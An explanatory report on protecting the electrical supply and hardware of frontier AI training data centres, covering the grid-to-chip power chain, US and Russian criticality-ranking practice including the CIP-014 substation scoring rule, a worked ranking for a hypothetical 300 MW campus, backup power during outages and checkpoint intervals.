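# Protecting frontier AI training compute and its electrical power supply

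## What is being protected, and how does electricity reach the chips?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of their day, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months. The largest data centres that house these chips can draw as much electricity as a big city. Training stops if the chips, their cooling or their electricity fail. Protecting training compute (computing capacity) therefore means protecting a chain of equipment that runs from distant power stations to the chips. The operator, the private company that owns or runs the data centre, controls only part of that chain. Much of the rest belongs to the utility, the company that delivers grid electricity to the site.

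### The training cluster

A training cluster consists of many thousands of AI chips, networked to work on one training run. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in small steps. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Meta. The cluster holds several copies of the model, called replicas, each spread over thousands of GPUs. In every step, each replica processes its own batch of data and computes gradients, which give the direction and size of the change each weight needs. The GPUs then exchange their gradients, add them up and apply the same total, so that all replicas are identical again before the next step. A normal step takes about 20 seconds.

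The exchange requires the GPUs to work in step. The sum is incomplete until the slowest GPU has delivered its share, so in ordinary synchronous training one failed GPU halts all the others. The software then restarts every GPU from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state.

Reliable parts only partly solve the problem at this scale. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on GPU communication software, cites an estimate that if each link between a server's network card and the nearest switch fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will have its first link failure in less than half an hour. Five years is about 43,800 hours, which divided by 100,000 links gives 26 minutes. For failures of all kinds at 100,000 GPUs, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an interval of roughly 30 minutes, and Meta's engineers put it at 18. A synchronous restart at that size takes up to 10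 minutes, which would leave only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time, for training. By contrast, a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time training.

Lockstep is a design choice that engineers are relaxing. The Meta system restarts only the replica that contains the failed GPU while the others continue, which cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes one of a wider family of methods that let parts of a cluster proceed without waiting for one another. These designs let a run continue after losing a server, but the run still stops if all its replicas lose power at once.

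Power failures do not seem to be the usual cause of interruptions to training runs. In the 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues counted 678 unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPU memory caused 155 and cooling caused 2, and their list has no entry for loss of site power. This was one job at one company, and a few causes remained unknown. Still, it suggests that power and cooling deserve attention more because a single failure can take down a lot of equipment than because failures are frequent.

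### From power station to rack

Voltage is the pressure that drives a current through a wire, and power, measured in watts, is voltage multiplied by current. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. The power a customer draws is called its load. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a load of 1 MW uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) every hour. A wire loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current. Sending the same power through the same wire at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current and cuts the loss to a hundredth, so grids carry electricity at high voltage and reduce the voltage close to the user. Grid electricity is alternating current (AC), which reverses direction and completes 50 or 60 cycles a second, a rate called the frequency. Chips need direct current (DC), which flows one way.

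A transformer at the power station raises the generator's voltage for transmission, according to an infrastructure brief from the University of Washington. High-voltage lines then carry the power over long distances. *Power from The Grid*, a textbook chapter from the University of Texas at Arlington, gives typical line capacities of about 215 megavolt-amperes (roughly, megawatts) at 138,000 volts, 896 at 345,000 volts and 1,500 at 500,000 volts. A site that draws more than a gigawatt needs either a line from the top voltage classes or several smaller ones.

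The lines end at a substation, where transformers change the voltage and switches connect or isolate lines. Substations also contain protection and control equipment, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Protection equipment detects a fault, such as a short circuit, and cuts off the affected section before the damage spreads. The substation at a large data centre lowers the supply to medium voltage (thousands or tens of thousands of volts) for distribution around the campus.

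*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traces the remaining stages. Another transformer lowers the supply to around 480 volts. The uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics, carries the load when grid power fails or sags, long enough for backup generation to take over. Backup generation usually means diesel generators that start only when grid power is lost. On-site generation, by contrast, means a power plant at the site that supplies it in normal operation.

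From the UPS, power goes to the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over 2 metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in other data centres. Power supplies convert the AC to DC at 48 volts, converters on each tray of chips reduce it to about 12 volts, and regulators beside the chip deliver roughly 1 volt. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage requires more current, so a 1 MW rack, a size that designers now expect, would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts but only 1,250 at 800 volts. This is the main reason the industry is moving to 800-volt DC racks.

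| Stage | Typical voltage | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|
| Power station | Raised for transmission | Utility or power producer; sometimes the operator, if on site |
| Transmission line | 69,000 to 765,000 V | Utility |
| Substation at the site | Transmission to medium voltage | Utility, operator or both |
| Building transformer | Medium voltage to about 480 V | Operator |
| UPS | About 480 V | Operator |
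| Rack power supply | 48 V DC; 800 V DC in newer designs | Operator |
| Tray converter and chip regulator | About 12 V, then about 1 V | Operator |

### Where the operator's control ends

Of the items in the table, the substation is the one for which responsibility is changing. Charlton writes in *The substation is no longer someone else's problem* that data-centre projects used to begin at the low-voltage switchboard and leave everything upstream to the utility, but operators now increasingly build high-voltage equipment and sometimes run it. Charlton heads a firm that commissions such equipment, so he has an interest in the trend, but utilities report similar arrangements. The Memphis utility, MLGW, said in a letter quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Utility firm MLGW defends support of xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee* that xAI would build a substation and MLGW would then take ownership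 of its portion. A later note from MLGW lists further substation work and transmission upgrades at xAI's expense. The utility group AEP has said that Amazon will pay for the substations and lines that serve its data centres in Louisiana.

A data centre operator does not gain control over electrical equipment just by paying for it. The formal boundary between the utility's equipment and the customer's is the point of interconnection. The utility has some authority on the customer's side of that boundary, while the data centre operator has no comparable powers over the utility. Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar (2026), in *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections*, compared the rules of seven North American utilities and grid operators. Nearly all of them review and approve the customer's protection system before they switch on the supply. The Californian utility PG&E requires a customer that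 has separated from the grid to get permission before reconnecting. Southern Company can temporarily reduce or disconnect a load that disturbs power quality, and it may include a data centre in load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to prevent the wider grid from collapsing.

The customer's side can be split further, because the operator may not be the company whose model is being trained. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user.

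### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and moving air cannot carry away the heat from a rack that draws more than 100 kilowatts. Instead, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit. Chillers, which work like refrigerators, then expel the heat outdoors, often with the help of cooling towers in which some of the water evaporates.

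The pumps, chillers and fans run on electricity too. Song and colleagues put cooling at 10% to 20% of a data centre's power. If batteries fed only the racks, the chips would keep running and heating up without cooling, and would soon have to slow down or switch off. An operator that wants to keep a training run going through a power failure has to supply backup power to both the chips and the cooling equipment.

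### How large the sites are

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November 2026, ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first at about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. The cluster that trained GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, consumed about 30 MW, according to an estimate in *Compute in America* (2025), a series by the US think tank Institute for Progress.

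These figures cover "IT power", the capacity needed for the computing hardware alone. If the hardware at New Carlisle ran at full capacity all year, it would use 1,037 MW × 8,760 hours, or about 9.1 million MWh, which is close to the yearly consumption of Seattle. To account for cooling and other overheads at a company like Amazon, Epoch by default multiplies IT power by about 1.2 at peak, which would bring the total to nearly 11 million MWh.

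The sum is a rough upper bound. Epoch infers the capacities from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity. Sites draw less power than their capacity at least some of the time, and a site may divide its chips among many jobs instead of using them all for one training run.

### What an operator can lose

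When a training run stops, the operator loses time on expensive hardware. The Institute for Progress put the cost of building a data centre with Nvidia's H100 chips at about $45,000 per GPU in 2024, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity adds only about 5% to that. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs about $128,000 for every hour it is idle, or about $94 million a month. Stopping saves little on electricity by comparison, so operators aim to run close to full capacity around the clock.

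If a training run stops but a recent checkpoint survives, the loss is the minutes of work since the last save plus the time to restart. If every copy of the checkpoints has been destroyed or corrupted, the run has to start over. Losing three months of work on the same cluster would mean losing about $280 million of chip time.

Equipment losses include destroyed chips, transformers and other hardware. Rebuilding that 100,000-GPU site would cost about $4.5 billion at the 2024 price, and Epoch AI puts construction and computing equipment at Stargate Abilene at $32 billion. A component's price is a poor guide to its importance. A large transformer costs a tiny fraction of what the chips behind it cost, but without it they may have no power. The average wait for a new transformer roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Song and colleagues.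 Destroying equipment therefore also causes a loss of time, which depends on how long replacements take to arrive.

All of these are losses of availability, which means having working compute when the operator needs it. Secrecy, which means keeping the model out of other hands, is a separate aim that dominates much of the policy debate. The Institute for Progress, for example, bases its case for better security on the theft of models. A thief can copy a model's weights without interrupting the training run, and a burnt-out transformer stops the run without revealing any secrets. The aims can also conflict, since storing extra copies of a checkpoint elsewhere guards against loss but gives a thief more places to look. An operator also cannot protect a site by hiding it, because the cooling equipment of a gigawatt data centre is visible in satellite images.

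### What can cause the loss

Accidents include failed parts, fires and mistakes during maintenance. Weather can bring down lines or leave a region short of power, as in the Texas heatwaves of 2023, when the state's grid operator repeatedly asked customers to use less. A grid fault can disturb the voltage at many sites at once. In July 2024, a fault on a 230,000-volt line in Virginia led data centres drawing 1,500 MW to drop off the grid. Intrusion means unauthorised access to computer systems, including operational technology (the computers and controllers that run switches, generators and pumps). A physical attack damages equipment on purpose, at the data centre or at a utility's installation many kilometres away. Ordered curtailment is a reduction in supply that the grid operator imposes or that a contract allows. Accepting it can be a condition of getting power. The Tennessee Valley Authority,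 the federal power producer that supplies Memphis, required xAI to develop a programme for reducing its load at peak demand, according to Louisville Public Media's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024).

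## How does critical-infrastructure practice decide which assets are essential?

An operator cannot guard every pump, cable and transformer against every cause of failure, so it has to decide which matter most. Governments have faced the same decision over power grids, water supplies and telephone networks for decades. They use criticality assessment, which means ranking assets by the harm their loss would cause and the time needed to replace them. Officials developed the practice to protect whole countries, but most of it also applies to a single data centre.

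### Why lists of assets fell short

A 2001 US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. To apply this definition, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked states to nominate assets for a database. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear power plants and dams. San Francisco listed its entire light rail system as one asset, while New York City listed subway stations individually.

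The mismatch between the two cities is a deeper problem than the petting zoos, which were embarrassing but easy to delete. It arises because the size of a loss depends on where the assessor draws the boundary of the asset. A rail system looks vital when it is listed as one asset, but each station looks dispensable when listed separately, even though the stations together make up much of the system. Anyone ranking the parts of a data centre faces the same choice, since a substation can be listed as one entry or as a hundred components.

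In 2007 Congress required a stricter, classified list. DHS eventually judged nominations against thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and harm to national security. By May 2021 the list was down to 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top level. But officials and other users told Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that the results were of little use. Some states had declined to take part, and several said they lacked the expertise to model how a failure would spread through a complex system.

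During the Second World War, Allied planners struggled to identify the few industrial plants on which the Axis war economy depended, and the economy often absorbed the loss of the plants they chose. An asset is essential only as long as nothing else can do its job, and a list of assets doesn't show what could replace them. US policy therefore moved gradually towards protecting functions, the services that have to keep running whichever equipment provides them. The Congressional Research Service describes current practice as a hybrid, in which agencies still select assets to protect but also try to reduce dependence on any single asset.

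### The method in five steps

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, published its first set of 55 National Critical Functions in April 2019. *National Critical Functions* defines them in nearly the same words as the 2001 law, but refers to functions of government and the private sector instead of systems and assets. The *National Critical Functions Set* groups them under four verbs (connect, distribute, manage and supply) and lists transmitting electricity separately from distributing it. CISA's work with these functions follows the same broad sequence as the grid rules described later.

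The assessor begins by naming the function that must continue, and the wording determines what counts as a loss. An operator that writes "keep the campus supplied with power" will list transformers and cables. If it writes "finish the training run by June", it will also have to list checkpoints, cooling water and the engineers who know how to restart the job.

The assessor then maps everything the function depends on. CISA (2021) calls this functional decomposition and includes processes and governance as well as technology. For a data centre, the assessor can work backwards from the chips. The chips need power at the rack, the rack needs a UPS, the UPS needs a transformer, and all of them need cooling and controls. If two branches of the map depend on the same item, its failure disables both.

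For each item on the map, the assessor estimates how much of the function would stop if it failed, and for how long. A blown fuse that darkens a whole building for an hour does far less harm than a broken transformer that darkens a third of it for a year. Multiplying the two estimates gives a crude score for ranking the items. The estimates are usually too rough to support an exact order, which is a good reason to sort items into a few bands. CISA (2019) accordingly planned a "tiered" register of risks.

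Last, someone must take responsibility for the assets near the top of the list. This is the most political step because private companies own much of the infrastructure, and the company that would pay for protection is often not the one a failure would hurt most. It is also the step changing the most in the United States. In March 2025, DHS ended the legal framework under which agencies and companies had discussed such matters in confidence, and the Trump administration began shifting responsibility to the states, some of which had lacked the expertise needed for DHS's earlier list.

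CISA's approach changed again in October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that the agency will focus on infrastructure whose disruption would do the most harm, give less priority to approaches that treat all hazards alike, and help the White House develop a National Risk Register.

### Ranking companies

The US government also ranks the companies that own the assets. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to propose a cyber strategy, recommended a special category for the most important owners of infrastructure, now known as systemically important entities. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said in 2021 that the agency was classifying companies partly by their economic centrality and network centrality (ExecutiveGov, 2021). RAND's *Identifying and Prioritizing Systemically Important Entities* (2023),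 written for CISA, proposes that an analyst first select companies by their potential to affect National Critical Functions, then order them by size and by how many connections they have to other companies.

A presidential memorandum of April 2024 made such a list of companies official policy but left the method to the agencies. According to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, the list will guide federal priorities. Listing companies avoids the boundary problem that San Francisco and New York ran into, since it is fairly clear what a company includes. But listing a utility does not identify which of its many transformers need physical protection. It is also unsettled whether AI training sites count as critical infrastructure, though the US cyber strategy of March 2026 names data centres among the infrastructure to identify, prioritise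 and harden, according to Mondaq's *White House's New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries*.

### CIP-002: ranking the grid's computers

On the electricity grid, asset rankings lead to binding duties. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which NERC or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can enforce in the United States once FERC has approved them. The security standards are called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards.

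Grid companies use the CIP-002 standard to rate the computer systems that run their equipment as high, medium or low impact, according to the harm that failure or misuse could do to the grid. The rating depends on what the system controls, so a cheap controller at a major installation can rank above an expensive server at a minor one. Other CIP standards set stricter requirements for higher-impact systems.

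In such a scheme, definitions matter as much as numbers because they determine a site's level before anyone has studied it. In March, FERC (2026) approved a new version, CIP-002-8, with an updated definition of "control center". It expects the change to help companies identify risks and protect high-risk assets.

### Metcalf and CIP-014

CIP-014, the standard for the physical security of substations, was a response to a 2013 rifle attack on a substation at Metcalf, California. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) describes the attack as a turning point for the US power sector. Utilities across the country reorganised their security programmes, and Congress and FERC opened proceedings.

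On 7 March 2014, FERC ordered NERC to produce a standard within 90 days. NERC met the deadline by shortening its usual comment and voting periods (FERC, 2014). FERC approved the standard, CIP-014-1, that November, less than two years after the shooting. According to FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014), the standard's purpose was to improve security at the most critical facilities and so make the whole grid less vulnerable to physical attack.

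"Most critical" has a specific meaning here. It covers transmission substations, and the control centres that run them, whose loss in an attack could cause one of three things: instability, in which voltage or frequency swings out of control; uncontrolled separation, in which the grid breaks into islands; or cascading, in which one outage sets off the next. The standard has six requirements:

1. The company that owns the substations assesses which of them could cause such an event if they were put out of action.
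2. An independent third party verifies the assessment.
3. If another company runs the control centre for a critical substation, the owner notifies it.
4. The companies responsible evaluate the threats to each critical site and its vulnerabilities to physical attack.
5. They write a physical security plan for the site and carry it out.
6. An independent third party reviews the evaluation and the plan.

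The first two requirements produce the ranking, and the rest assign and check the duties. The outside reviewers are included because an owner that finds none of its substations critical avoids the cost of protecting them.

Fully assessing every substation would take a lot of engineering time, so a scoring rule limits the number that owners have to assess. Any substation that operates at 500 kilovolts (kV, thousands of volts) or more is in scope. For a substation between 200 and 499 kV, the owner adds up the weights of its lines to other transmission substations. NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), a draft of the newest version, sets the weight at 700 for a line of 200 to 299 kV and 1,300 for one of 300 to 499 kV. Lines below 200 kV do not count. The substation is in scope if the total exceeds 3,000 and its lines lead to at least three other substations.

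A substation with two 345 kV lines and one 230 kV line scores 2 × 1,300 + 700 = 3,300, so the owner has to assess it, provided the lines lead to three different places. Without the 230 kV line, the score is 2,600, which is too low to require an assessment. Four 230 kV lines score 2,800, which is also too low, but a fifth raises the total to 3,500.

The sum does not account for the load that a substation serves. At the typical line capacities given earlier, two 345 kV lines could carry nearly 1,800 MW, enough for a campus larger than any now operating. The substation at the end of them would score 2,600 whether it supplied that campus or a small town. This makes sense for a standard meant to prevent the collapse of the grid, but a customer that depends on such a substation is concerned about losing its own supply.

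In December 2022 FERC told NERC to re-examine the physical security standard, CIP-014, and NERC concluded that the scoring criteria were appropriate. They cover all 500 kV substations and most of those at 345 kV, and NERC's analysis did not suggest that attacks on further sites would bring down the grid, according to DAA's *NERC Files Report on Effectiveness on CIP-014 Physical Security Standard*. But owners carried out the subsequent assessments inconsistently, and some could not support their decisions with adequate technical studies, according to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), a note by Ontario's grid operator.

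The fourth version of the standard requires owners to document their method. They must calculate how power would flow once the grid has settled after a loss (a steady-state study) and simulate the moments right after the loss (a dynamic study), because the grid may fail before it settles. They must also account for nearby facilities when they consider an attack. The other five requirements are renumbered but unchanged in substance. FERC approved the new version on 10 September 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter. The calculations above should still hold, since the draft kept the line weights and NERC saw no need to widen the scope.

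All these duties fall on companies that own or run parts of the grid, though data centre companies may soon have some as well. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) directed NERC in July to write standards for large computing loads, and in October NERC proposed to register the owners and operators of those loads. But the order concerns the risk that data centres pose to the grid, so registration would not place a campus on any list of assets to protect.

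### Russia's three classes

Russia has started to rank the data centres themselves. The Ministry of Digital Development has approved recommendations for protecting them from drone attacks, The Insider reported in October 2026, citing the newspaper *Kommersant*. They divide critical data centres into three categories:

| Category | Data centres covered |
|---|---|
| K1 | Strategic sites; damage to one would interrupt the work of government for an hour or more |
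| K2 | Sites that run systems on which the economy or society of a region, or a whole industry, relies |
| K3 | Company sites; an outage would hurt mainly the company itself |

Each category has its own security requirements. One proposal is to put strategic data centres that are still under construction underground or in bunkers.

The scheme is closer to CISA's functions than to CIP-014. A data centre's category depends on who would be harmed by its loss, not on its power draw or price. A commercial site used only to train models would probably fall into K3 even if it drew a gigawatt, because interrupting a run harms hardly anyone outside the company in the short term. A much smaller site that ran software for a ministry could be K1. The one-hour limit also shows how much the tolerable length of an outage depends on the function. Losing tax or police databases for an hour can be serious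 for a government, whereas interrupting training for that long only costs the company money.

### Ranking the parts of a 300 MW campus

An operator that wants to know which of its assets are essential to training has to rank them itself. For example, a hypothetical campus draws 300 MW, including cooling, all for one training run that started 60 days ago. Two 138 kV lines supply the campus from the same utility substation, and each can carry about 215 MW. Switchgear (the switches and circuit breakers that join the lines to the transformers) feeds three 100 MW transformers, one for each building. Each building has its own cooling plant and ten 10 MW UPS units, each serving separate racks.

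The function to protect is completing the training run, so an asset's score is the computing power lost if the asset fails, in megawatts, multiplied by the days until that power is restored. The calculation assumes that the run can continue on whatever still has power and cooling, that buildings cannot share power, and that backup generation covers only the first few hours of an outage. The restoration times are guesses for this example. The 500 days for a transformer reflects the long wait for large units.

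| Asset lost | Computing lost (MW) | Days to restore | Score (MW-days) | Score with a spare transformer and a second checkpoint copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transformer | 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 1,500 |
| Only copy of the checkpoint | 300, spent on repeating work | 60 | 18,000 | 300 |
| Campus switchgear | 300 | 30 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Cooling plant of one building | 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Utility substation | 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
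| One UPS unit | 10 | 90 | 900 | 900 |
| One incoming line | 85 | 3 | 255 | 255 |
| Backup generators | 0 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

The transformer ranks first by a wide margin, although it serves only a third of the campus. The 500-day wait is a guess, but the transformer would still rank first unless the wait fell below 180 days.

If the operator buys one spare transformer, keeps it close by and can install it in 15 days, the score falls to 100 × 15 = 1,500, and the transformer drops from first place to fifth. Its load and exposure to damage have not changed, but it now has a substitute. The spare covers only one failure. If a single event destroyed two transformers, the operator would replace one in 15 days and wait 500 for the other, a loss of 51,500 MW-days. The same event might also destroy a spare stored right beside the working units.

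The checkpoint ranks second because losing it would make the chips spend 60 days repeating work while still drawing 300 MW. No chip would shut down, so an engineer working from a wiring diagram would not have listed it. The checkpoint is also the only entry whose score grows during the run, by 300 MW-days every day, so after 167 days it would overtake even a transformer without a spare. Keeping a second copy elsewhere, never more than a day old, limits the loss to one day's work and is probably the cheapest protective measure for this campus.

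The operator knows least about the utility substation. The estimate of ten days might be right if the utility has spare equipment and far too low if it does not, and only the utility has the information to settle it. At 100 days the score would be 30,000, and the substation, which the operator does not own, would be the most critical asset left after the two improvements.

### What a ranking can miss

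These scores measure harm but not likelihood. The US legal definition also refers only to the consequences of a loss. Leaving out likelihood is defensible for deliberate attacks, since nobody has good figures for how often they will occur. For ordinary breakdowns, an operator can include failure rates. Suppose that 1% of transformers and 5% of UPS units fail in a year. The campus would then expect to lose 3 × 0.01 × 50,000 = 1,500 MW-days a year to transformers and 30 × 0.05 × 900 = 1,350 to UPS units, which makes the two almost equally important. With the spare in place, the figure for transformers drops to 45, and UPS units cause 30 times as much expected loss.

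A ranking of single losses also misses combinations. Each incoming line scores only 255, because the other line can still carry 215 MW. If both fail together, the campus loses all 300 MW for three days, or 900 MW-days, about 3.5 times the score of one line. With a threshold of 600, neither line would make the list, although the pair should. Backup generators score zero because nothing stops when they alone fail, yet the chips need them to keep running through the first hours of a grid failure.

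Officials interviewed by GAO in 2022 described this flaw in the national list. They said an attack or a weakness could affect many assets within a short time, with each loss below the threshold but the total nationally significant. Regulators have begun to respond. The new CIP-014 requires owners to consider nearby facilities, and in March 2026 FERC approved baseline security controls for low-impact computer systems because a coordinated attack on many of them could disrupt the grid.

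Checking combinations is much easier for a campus than for a country. The table lists 40 items of power and cooling equipment for the invented campus, excluding backup generators. These form 780 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. The 1,404 assets on the national list form nearly a million pairs, and somebody would have to work out how the failures in each pair interact.

Critical-infrastructure practice is also biased towards size. RAND's procedure ranks companies by size as well as by connections. A proposed federal rule on reporting cyber incidents, published in April 2024, uses a threshold based on number of employees or revenue, with extra criteria for certain sectors. Its justification is that attackers are more likely to choose large companies and that the consequences are likely to be worse. Size is also easy to measure, whereas dependence has to be traced link by link, and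 much of the information is held by companies that may not want to share it.

Ranking assets by price or power rating fails when a small asset has no substitute. Suppose the three cooling plants on the campus share one water pipe, which takes five days to repair. The pipe would rank near the bottom, but if it broke, the campus would lose all 300 MW for those five days. That is 1,500 MW-days, as much as it would lose if a transformer with a spare failed. The campus substation is a similar case under the grid standard CIP-014. Both of its lines run at 138 kV, below the lowest voltage the standard counts, so it scores zero, but the operator would lose 9,000 MW-days if its switchgear were destroyed.

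## What happens to a training run when grid power fails?

The backup generators that scored zero in the campus ranking matter once the grid fails, and how much depends on the length of the outage. Batteries can cover a half-second outage. An hour-long outage needs generators or a decision to let the run stop, and a week-long one needs diesel deliveries.

### The first seconds: batteries

Most grid disturbances are short. A fault on a distant line pulls the voltage down until protection equipment cuts off the line, usually within a few cycles of the alternating current (about 17 milliseconds each at 60 Hz). Capacitors in the server power supplies can keep the servers running for only a small fraction of a second. If the sag lasts longer and the site has no UPS, 100,000 chips can shut down even though people nearby notice only a flicker of the lights. GPU memory loses its contents without power,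 so the run loses all its work since the last checkpoint.

A UPS prevents this. Its batteries need to last only minutes, because the generators then take over. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, put the design load of a 100,000-GPU training facility at about 131 MW, including cooling. Carrying that load for five minutes takes 131 × 5/60, or about 11 MWh of battery. Carrying it for four hours takes 524 MWh. (The switch to batteries also removes the load from the grid, which can cause trouble for everyone else connected to it.)

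Training can wear out backup batteries because hundreds of thousands of GPUs raise and lower their power draw together, within milliseconds. Malik's Bloomberg article *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts. It reports that batteries, generators and cooling systems are malfunctioning or wearing out far sooner than expected. According to a condensed version published by allAfrica, *Ai's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centres*, some batteries needed replacing within months or even weeks. Most of these accounts don't name a site, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is. But an operator that relies on a UPS has to test it under the load that training produces.

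### Seconds to minutes: generators or an orderly shutdown

If the grid does not return, the generators start, synchronise with one another and take over the load. Each is fairly small. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* gives a usual size of 2 to 4 MW and mentions an Amazon data centre in Manassas, Virginia, with 93 generators of 2.5 MW each. The 131 MW facility would need 53 generators of 2.5 MW, plus a few spares.

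The alternative is an orderly shutdown. The software finishes the current training step, saves a checkpoint and shuts the servers down while the pumps carry away the remaining heat. A step takes about 20 seconds at Meta. *From Detection to Recovery* estimates that saving a checkpoint takes 18 to 32 seconds on a cluster of 504 GPUs. If a larger cluster can save as quickly, a minute of battery power is enough to preserve almost all the work. The storage system and the network leading to it also need battery power, because the checkpoint can't be saved without them.

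An orderly stop is easier when the operator has some warning, as with curtailment. *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices* (2026) models a site that has to reduce its load when the grid is short of capacity. In the model, servers can shut down only in time slots when a checkpoint permits it, and the model assumes they can restart within 15 minutes.

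The operator can also slow the chips down instead of stopping them completely. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes limiting the power GPUs draw and using scheduling software to pause less important jobs. The last few percent of a chip's speed take the most extra power, so a small slowdown saves a useful amount of power. This helps an operator whose generators can power only part of the campus.

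### Minutes to hours: cooling and restart

The chips cannot return to full power until the cooling works. Generators alone would not have kept several buildings running during one winter outage at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The weather disrupted the liquid cooling equipment and took the buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*.

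Next, the software has to rebuild the run, in stages that Salpekar and colleagues timed at Meta. Finding a replacement for a failed GPU can take up to five minutes, unless spares are standing by. Setting up the connections between GPUs takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step can then take several minutes because the software has to prepare data and compile code.

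Meta's recovery time of up to 10 minutes applies when one part has failed and the other servers still have power. After a blackout every server has to boot, and some will probably fail to come back, so 10 minutes is closer to a minimum. Meta's newer method, in which a recovering replica copies the model's state from healthy GPUs, doesn't work in a blackout because no healthy GPUs remain, so the run has to restart from a checkpoint in storage. An operator that saves to storage less often because it relies on copies in GPU memory will lose more work when the power fails.

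Loading can be slow even on a small cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* describes the training of Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters. Loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average, although the storage system ran at only about a fifth of its maximum read speed. At one point, a software bottleneck made start-up take more than 8 hours.

Restarts can also fail. The cluster's software made 12 series of automatic retries, and a third of the series succeeded, compared with 12.5% for manual recovery. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without them. The samples are small and come from one cluster, but a plan that allows 30 minutes for a restart is probably optimistic.

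### Days: fuel

Diesel generators can run for up to 96 hours on fuel stored on site, according to Latitude Media. After that they depend on deliveries. A litre of diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a good generator turns roughly 40% of it into electricity. Generators supplying a 131 MW load would therefore burn nearly 800,000 litres a day, or about 26 road tankers of 30,000 litres each.

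A storm that cuts grid power can also stop fuel tankers, and a contract for priority deliveries is of little use if the supplier cannot reach the site. When a winter storm hit every county in Texas, roads in many parts of the state were so icy that no trucks moved for days, a fuel industry representative told Data Center Knowledge. One data centre operator eventually had to find a supplier outside the state.

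Air-quality rules can limit how long backup generators run, even when fuel remains. In the United States, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces stricter permit requirements. Epoch AI estimates that backup generation on a gigawatt scale could emit that much in a few hours. Short disturbances add to the total too, because a site that switches to diesel for a problem lasting seconds may stay on it for hours.

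### Checkpoints and the Young-Daly rule

A training run can survive a power failure because software can save its complete state in a checkpoint. According to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling training performance, a checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the optimiser's state and the random number generators' seeds. The optimiser turns gradients into changes to the parameters, and it keeps running averages of past gradients. Without those averages, the resumed run would behave differently from the one that stopped.

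All this makes a checkpoint much larger than the model's weights. Solar Open's checkpoint took up about 1,295 gigabytes, or nearly 13 bytes per parameter, whereas the weights alone would need 2 bytes per parameter in a common format. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives this size as one reason operators do not save after every step. Another is that copying so much data out of GPU memory disrupts the computation.

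The operator therefore has to choose an interval. Frequent saves waste time on saving, and infrequent saves waste time on repeating lost work. If a save takes δ minutes and happens every T minutes, saving costs a fraction δ/T of the time. If failures happen on average every M minutes, each destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a fraction T/(2M). The total is

δ/T + T/(2M).

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the Young-Daly rule:

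T = √(2 × δ × M).

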